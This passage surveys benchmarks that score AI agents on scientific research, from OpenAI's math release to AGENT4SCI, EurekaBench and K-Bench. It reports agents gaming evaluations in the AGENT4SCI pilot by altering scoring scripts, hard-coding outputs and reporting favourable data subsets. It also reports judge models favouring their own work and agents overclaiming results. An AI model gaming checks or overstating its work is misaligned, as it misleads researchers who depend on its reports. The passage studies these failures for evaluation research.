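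Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main result. A grader that counted papers with working Lean code would still give these 38 full credit for theorems the computer hadn't checked.

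### Why the 4,000 matters

A list of 372 successes is impressive, but it doesn't reveal how often the model succeeds. It could come from 400 attempts or 40,000. The denominator turns the list into a rate:

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9.3%

That rate includes partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, by OpenAI's count, and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. A mathematician who gives the model a similar problem should therefore expect it to fail most of the time, which is hard to tell from the list.

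Counting the failed problems also raises the estimate of computing time per result. The three-hour average covers only the problems on which the model produced a result. If the failures took as long as the successes, each success required about 32 hours of computing. This figure is rough, because some failures may have ended sooner or run longer.

The rate still depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that it is much lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. In September, a panel of mathematicians that advises AI companies had asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published the average computing time and the number of problems attempted, but prompts for only ten of the proofs.

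### Unsolved problems as a benchmark

Unsolved problems are attractive as test questions in some ways, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist and a correct answer is valuable in itself. Experts have also already judged the problem worth solving, so the benchmark's designers don't have to assess its importance after seeing the answer.

Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 4,000 problems may have no proof that anyone could find. A failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability. Each problem can also be used only once. The 372 sets of results are now public, and a later model may have had access to them, so OpenAI can't fairly use the same problems to compare it with the earlier one. The remaining problems are harder on average.

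The label "unsolved" can also be wrong. In 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, said the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding those papers was useful, but it tested literature search rather than mathematical discovery. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because the proofs could be correct without being new.

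### Novelty and significance

The Erdős case shows why novelty is hard to grade automatically. A program can show that a result is old by finding an earlier version, but if its search finds nothing, the result still may not be new. The earlier version may use different terms, sit in an obscure journal or be unpublished.

Originality also raises questions of credit, which checking correctness doesn't settle. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported mathematicians' complaints that some earlier OpenAI results fell short of the field's academic norms. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

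Significance is even harder to test. Lean gives the same result for a trivial lemma as for a proof that mathematicians have sought for a century. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking. The ranking may be sensible, but a benchmark that used it would measure importance as ranked by AI models.

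People can't always judge significance quickly either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of any of October's results. One is a slightly faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, and he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value. If he is right, the results couldn't be fully scored for years.

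### The enzyme that Claude found

A finding that Anthropic announced in September 2026 raises all these difficulties, and no proof checker can help verify it. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found what the company described as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

Other scientists can look up the DNA and confirm that the pattern exists, but they can't tell from the databases what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October. Until somebody does laboratory experiments to find out, nobody can say whether the system is a useful tool or a curiosity.

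The finding's originality was also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Both accounts could be true, since two groups that search the same databases may find the same thing. An automatic novelty check of the published literature could not have found the overlap, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished.

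Mestre also thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If biologists told the agents which family of enzymes to look for, the agents carried out a large search well, but choosing the target themselves would be closer to what a scientist does. A grader given only the DNA sequence can't tell which happened, because the sequence is the same either way.

The finding is also a single success, and one enzyme system is not enough to estimate how many similar searches would find nothing. OpenAI's set of 4,000 problems is large enough to estimate how often its model fails.

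A company could settle some of this by registering its plans before a search begins, as researchers do for clinical trials. It would list the databases, the instructions to the agents and the number of searches, and later publish the failures along with the successes. Outsiders could then see how much people had contributed and calculate a success rate. They would still need a laboratory to find out what an enzyme does, and other biologists to tell them whether anyone had already found it.

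## How do science benchmarks score agents, and what have they found?

A real discovery has no established answer to check against, so designers of science benchmarks need a substitute. Some start from the known results of a published paper. Others invent a world or simulate data, measure how much an agent improves on an existing result, have language models grade the agent's evidence, or use requests from working scientists. The method they choose largely determines which part of research the score reflects.

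### Reproducing published work

The simplest form of reproduction is rerunning a paper's own code, as in CORE-Bench. The grader accepts a number within a 95% interval, which allows for small differences between runs (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, *SciResearch-Eval*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in a corrected version, so the benchmark no longer separates the best agents. A perfect score shows that an agent can rerun somebody else's analysis, but a faithful reproduction repeats any mistakes in the paper.

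In ScienceAgentBench, the agent writes the program itself, and the grader checks its output against an analysis from a published paper. GPT-5 scored 30% on it in the HAL runs described earlier. PaperBench is more demanding because the agent has to implement the methods of a machine-learning paper and run its experiments. Its rubrics break the papers into progressively smaller requirements, which Wang and colleagues count as 8,316 tasks. But the agent is given the paper, so the original scientists have already made the hardest choices.

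*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, hides the paper. It has 40 tasks in ten fields, and grading works like this:

1. Experts choose a published paper and write a rubric based on its main results.
2. The agent gets the research question, related papers and the raw data, but not the paper itself.
3. It analyses the data and writes a report.
4. The grader compares the report with the rubric's weighted criteria.

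In one astronomy task, the agent uses the masses and spins of two black holes to look for signs of a hypothetical low-mass particle. Summarising the measurements correctly is worth 20% of the score, and working out which particle masses the measurements rule out is worth 30%.

A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as strong as the paper's, and a higher score means it is stronger. Claude Code had the highest average of the seven research agents, at 21.5. Taking the best agent's result on each task gives an average of only 24.6. The most common failures included using a different experimental procedure from the paper's and presenting evidence that didn't match it. Some of these departures could have been reasonable alternatives, so the scores may be slightly too low, but probably not by enough to explain why they are so far below 50.

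### Invented worlds with hidden laws

In DiscoveryWorld, an agent explores a simulated world, runs experiments and forms hypotheses. The benchmark grades the agent on its procedure, whether it completes the task and whether it can explain what it found.

BoxingGym also measures how well an agent chooses its experiments, using a quantity called information gain:

information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − expected uncertainty after it

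Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories about a fish population, that it will keep growing or that it will level off. Its uncertainty is one bit, the amount that a single yes-or-no answer can settle. Counting the fish after a week gives no information if both theories predict the same number, but a count after ten years gives the full bit if the predictions clearly differ by then.

BoxingGym then tests the agent's understanding by having it write an explanation for a second agent, which uses the explanation to predict new outcomes. This makes it harder to pass with a vague explanation that sounds scientific. But the second agent might predict well from its own knowledge, so a fair test also needs to check how well it predicts without the explanation.

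A high score in an invented world shows that an agent can investigate something unfamiliar, but as the previous section explained, it doesn't show that the agent can tell whether there is a law to find.

### When the agent's simulator is wrong

Scientists also rely on models that leave things out. Weston and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether agents notice such omissions and work around them. The agent heats a plate of unknown material and records temperatures. It then fits a heat-flow simulator to the readings to estimate three properties, including how well the material conducts heat. It can design up to four more experiments.

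In some tasks, the simulator leaves out something that affects the plate, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides. The "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so the correct values are known exactly.

For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The score, for which lower is better, is

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

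Both distances are on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the true conductivity is 0.70, possible answers score as follows.

| Range | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | Precise and right | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | Vague but right | 0.60 |
| 1.15–1.25 | Precise and wrong | 8.66 |

The factor of 40 makes honesty the best strategy, because an agent gets the best expected score by giving its true 95% range.

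Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. The table shows how often their ranges contained the true value when the simulator lacked real physics and each model used its default reasoning setting. If an agent judged its uncertainty correctly, its ranges would contain the true value about 95% of the time.

| Model | Ranges containing the truth (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 |
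| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 |
| Four older or open models | 20–39 |

In one practice task, a plate's material conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator assumed that its conductivity was constant. The true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added some experiments with gentle heating, in which the conductivity barely changed, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus had enough data to get close to the true value, since extrapolating its results to no heating gives about 0.71.

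In every run with missing physics, Opus 5.5 also predicted a further measurement that it wasn't allowed to make, and the true value fell within its stated range, so a benchmark that graded only predictions would have passed it without revealing the problem.

Telling the three Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference, but more reasoning helped. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus gave ranges that contained the truth 97% of the time, though it wrote about 47,000 tokens per run instead of 3,500. Its poor result at the default setting therefore doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The older and open models that Weston and colleagues tried at higher settings gained almost nothing.

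The benchmark covers only one kind of laboratory problem and has no human scores. It is still unusually good evidence about scientific judgement, because the answers are exact and no language model grades them.

### Simulated data with a known cause

Much of modern biology consists of analysing large, messy datasets. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) simulates such datasets for 129 problems in genetics and related fields. The agent gets the files, brief context and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions on method. It has to find faults in the data, choose a statistical model and check the result. It passes if its final estimate is close enough to the correct value.

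The correct answer is the one the data support, which can differ from the number used to generate them. If the simulation sets a gene's effect at 0.40 but chance variation leaves an effect of 0.43 in the sample, a good analysis should find 0.43. Li and Ho also run plausible but mistaken analyses to make sure they give answers clearly different from the correct one, and outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems. These checks exclude questions with several sound answers, but questions about real datasets aren't guaranteed to have only one.

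In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had the highest pass rate on GeneBench-Pro, at 31.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.0%. Scores had risen quickly from GPT-5.2's 4.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored below 5% on the original, easier version. Li and Ho work at OpenAI, but 50 of the problems have gone to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Models often noticed a warning sign in the data but continued with the wrong analysis.

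*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) also requires agents to search thousands of possible causes. It simulates health records, genes and blood proteins for 54,000 people, and up to six of the proteins worsen a heart disease. One target looks promising because it improves heart scans, but it shortens lives. The proteins have anonymous labels, so an agent can't rely on published knowledge about them. None of the nine agents averaged more than 40 points out of 100.

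Anonymous labels matter because an agent may answer correctly without using the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this with 18 questions from BAISBench, which uses real measurements of single cells. They gave agents three versions of each dataset: the original, one without the evidence for the answer, and one in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

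Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. In one run, an agent had to identify the gene that marks a type of blood-vessel cell, but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the dataset. The agent noticed that it was missing, chose it anyway, and got full marks. Just 41% of the time, an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and changed its answer when the evidence was reversed.

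Some of this behaviour is defensible, since a biologist who saw a well-known gene in the wrong cells might reasonably suspect a labelling mistake. But the biologist should say so, and an agent that always trusts what it has read can't discover that the textbooks are wrong. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, which suggests that they could analyse the data but let prior knowledge override it. With only 18 questions, the exact percentages are uncertain.

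### Beating a measured baseline

Some research problems have a number that scientists want to improve, such as the error of a forecast. An agent scored on that number can earn credit for a method nobody has tried. MLE-bench compares agents with the leaderboards of 75 data-science competitions on Kaggle, and RE-Bench compares them with human experts on AI research tasks. *K-Bench* reports that in 2024, agents outscored the experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight. METR's November 2026 results, described earlier, probably make that comparison out of date.

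*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 11 scientific fields. Its benchmark, AGENT4SCI, has 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks. The tasks include forecasting carbon, designing RNA and removing noise from a dark-matter experiment. The agent starts with the best published model and has 12 hours and eight powerful graphics chips to improve it.

In a pilot with 12 tasks, agents gamed the evaluation on five. Some reported results only for a favourable part of the test data. Others altered the scoring script or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues therefore split each run into three stages:

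1. The agent improves the model without access to the test data.
2. A separate agent runs the submitted model on the test data.
3. An auditing agent reads the record of the run and looks for cheating.

For measures where higher is better, the score is

improvement = (agent's result − published result) / |published result| × 100

For errors, the sign is reversed. On the carbon task, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the error from 0.604 to 0.515, an improvement of 14.7%.

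The auditors found no cheating in the main experiment. Zhong and colleagues had three other agents audit half of the runs again, and they found none either. Auditors from all three model families caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. An auditor might miss a new kind of cheating, but hiding the test data prevents several known kinds.

| Agent | Average improvement (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4 |
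| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 4.4 |

At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, but the averages make the typical gain look larger than it was. Just over half of Opus's total gain came from two benchmarks, on power grids and images of Mars, and its median gain was 5.6%. Taking the best of four agents on each benchmark also favours lucky runs, so the smallest gains, of 1 or 2%, may be due to chance.

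Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting training settings or using a larger model. The agents also misjudged what was new. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough.

The average improvement roughly doubled, to 20.1% for Opus and 8.1% for GPT-5.4, when the agents were also instructed to read the literature, try bold ideas, and ask themselves every hour whether an expert would find their work interesting. With these instructions, Opus based the training for the power-grid task on Kirchhoff's laws, which govern electrical circuits, and cut the error by 91% instead of 64%. The default results therefore partly reflect what agents try without being told to.

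AGENT4SCI doesn't compare agents with humans working under the same conditions. The scientists who published the original models may have had less computing power, or may have stopped once the model was good enough to publish. It is useful if an agent can beat their result in 12 hours, but that doesn't show the agent is better at science than they are.

### Grading the insight

A model can predict well without helping anyone understand why something happens. *EurekaBench* scores prediction and understanding separately, on 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved. Ten are in neuroscience, seven are in astrophysics, and the rest are in four other fields. The agent gets a puzzling observation and a simulator, and has four hours to run experiments and propose a mechanism that explains the observation.

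Its submission includes a written explanation and a program that makes predictions. The grading has three parts:

- Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether the mechanism breaks any basic rule of the field.
- The program makes predictions for hidden test data and earns between 0 and 1 point on each criterion.
- The judges decide how many of the experts' insight questions the mechanism can answer. One set of questions, about Antarctic ice, includes why ice deforms differently when squeezed and stretched.

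Each judge's combined score is then

(prediction points + insights found) / (prediction criteria + insight questions)

or zero if the mechanism breaks a rule. An agent that earned 1.5 points on three prediction criteria and found four of nine insights would score 5.5/12, or 46%.

The figures in the next table are percentages, except in the last column, which counts the problems (out of 26) on which at least one judge found a broken rule.

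| Agent | Combined | Prediction | Insight | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7 | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4 | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6 | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 |
| Human scientists | 63.7 | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 |

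On average, the best agents fell just short of human scientists in predictive accuracy, although the paper's abstract says that agents surpass them. Agents trailed scientists by much more in insight. Experts who read the logs found that the agents often fitted the data and then presented the fit as an explanation. In one fusion problem, Fable 5.1 recognised that an effect might be a numerical error but didn't run the experiment that would have checked this.

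The comparison with humans favours the humans, because the experts based some of the insight questions on what human scientists had already found. An agent that discovered something else of value would get no credit for it. The scientists also weren't limited to four hours.

Other evidence suggests the judges were too generous to the agents. The judges could use the simulator to run extra experiments and see what followed from a mechanism. Without it, they credited Fable 5.1 with 22.7% of the insights instead of 42.4%, so they had apparently done some of the scientific work themselves. A fusion expert who reviewed several submissions thought Fable's was the best but compared it to the work of a master's student.

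When Fable 5.1 was shown the insight questions in advance, insights contributed 32.5 more points to its combined score on a neuroscience problem and 15.8 more on the fusion problem. Knowing the questions evidently helped it answer more of them, but nobody has such a list in real research.

### Grading the evidence for a claim

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents mostly on how well they support their own claims. Its 40 tasks use data from published studies in ten fields. The agent gets the data and a neutral research goal, and decides what to claim. A judge model, GLM-5.1, then scores each claim on 29 items in six groups, giving credit only for checks the agent carried out, not for checks it only proposed.

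| What the items cover | Points available | Share earned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable path from data to claim | 45 | 78–81 |
| Robustness to changes in method or sample | 15 | 9–14 |
| Controls and rival explanations | 15 | 11–16 |
| Support from independent data | 10 | Under 1 |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87 |
| A test that could disprove the claim | 5 | 29–33 |

For a task in which the agent's best two claims score S₁ and S₂, the total is

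0.6 × S₁ + 0.2 × S₂ + bonuses − penalties

Agents can earn up to 20 bonus points for making several well-supported claims and for matching findings from the original study. They lose points for claims that their own results contradict.

Four agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, and the differences were not statistically significant. All four used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, so the narrow range shows only that the scaffold made little difference to this model. About a quarter of each score came from bonuses.

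The separate shares in the table are more informative than the totals. In one chemistry task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but might come from the way a program filled in missing values. An agent can test this by trying another method, but the agents rarely ran such checks. The high novelty score is less impressive than it looks, because a new claim can be unimportant.

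The scores may be low partly because some tasks supply only one block of data, which makes independent support hard to obtain. A stronger model with reasoning turned on might also run more checks. No scientists have scored the same claims, so it's unclear how strict the judge is or what score a typical published paper would get.

### Requests from working scientists

*K-Bench* takes its tasks from real requests to an AI service for scientists. K-Dense, the company that runs the service, drew 200 user sessions at random and kept the first message and any attached files from each. It removed 22 tasks because at least one model refused them. Nine models then attempted the other 178 in the same scaffold, for a total of 1,602 runs.

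The requests have no reference answers, so three judge models opened the files each agent had produced and scored the work from 0 to 10 overall and on eight qualities, including accuracy and honesty. An 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, at 8.04, followed by Claude Opus 5 at about 7.6. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges. It gave Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. *K-Bench* measures this kind of bias as

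self-preference = (judge's score for itself − its average for others) − (other judges' score for it − their average for others)

The subtraction adjusts for how strict a judge is and for real differences in quality between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference was 0.83 points, about twice its lead. The other two judges both ranked Opus 5 first, by about 0.1 points, so the test doesn't show which model did better.

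The results are more useful for showing how agents fail. The judges found overclaiming, where an agent says more than its work supports, in 31.4% of their assessments. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All nine models scored lower for scientific accuracy than for communication, so a reader who sees only the summary may overestimate the quality of the analysis. Nearly half of the runs produced no output file, although some requests needed only a written answer.

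No scientist scored this work, so the 8-point line is the judges' estimate of what scientists would accept. Two of the judges scored two models that high, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored none that high. The agents couldn't ask follow-up questions, even though users often didn't fully state their goals.

SciWorkBench, the set of 98 laboratory tasks from the previous section, has a similar problem with its judge. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, and report 57.38 points for GPT-5.6 Sol itself in Codex and 57.31 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. They hid the models' identities, but *K-Bench* had done so too, so the 0.07-point lead is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol did better. The scaffold mattered much more than it did on *TruthInsightBench*. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47.0 in Claude Code and 32.9 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 in Claude Code and 37.6 in Codex.

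### Which parts of research remain unmeasured?

All of these benchmarks give the agent a problem that someone else chose. Even *TruthInsightBench* supplies a research goal, along with data that its designers have checked to make sure there is something to find. Scientists have to choose problems without that assurance, and a poor choice can waste years. AARRI-Bench, which Wang and colleagues based on the work of a research intern, comes somewhat closer to testing this choice. One group of its 82 tasks covers independent judgement, including recognising when a line of research is a dead end, although abandoning a bad idea is easier than choosing a promising problem. The best agents passed 76.9% of that group, but judging by the percentages, it probably has only 13 tasks.

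None of these benchmarks has an agent run a physical experiment. *SciResearch-Eval* comes closest, but its plate of material is simulated and can go wrong only in ways its designers programmed. In a laboratory, a sample might be contaminated or an instrument might drift, and the agent would have to notice that something had gone wrong.

Benchmarks only partly test whether agents can recognise a surprising result. *EurekaBench* gives the agent the puzzling observation at the start, so the agent doesn't have to notice it. Weston and colleagues do test whether an agent notices that its simulator is wrong, and Zhang and Li test whether it responds to evidence that contradicts what it knows. In both cases, the surprise bears directly on the question the agent is answering. A harder test would hide an anomaly in data collected for another purpose and measure whether the agent pursued it. The test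 would also need to include anomalies with ordinary explanations, or an agent could pass by treating every odd reading as a discovery.

The benchmarks also don't measure whether other scientists would accept an agent's work, except through the experts' comments on selected *EurekaBench* submissions. Referees could measure this by applying METR's method for code patches, described earlier, to research reports by agents and people.

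### Do the scores predict real research results?

None of the results above shows that agents with higher scores produce better research. *TruthInsightBench* explicitly rejects that interpretation of its scores, because confirming a discovery takes new data, new experiments and independent teams. AGENT4SCI is the closest to practice, since its agents improved models that scientists had built for real problems. But reducing a model's error on a test set may not help answer a scientific question.

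Zhang and Li report that ranking agents by how well their answers follow the evidence produces a very different order from ranking them by accuracy. If following the evidence matters more in research, where the answer isn't in any textbook, the usual accuracy score could put the wrong agent first.

A direct test would give several agents the same open problems and have independent laboratories try to replicate their findings. Researchers could then see which benchmark best predicted the agents' success. They would need many problems, because one or two lucky discoveries could decide the ranking. Newer models would also probably have replaced the agents before the laboratories finished.
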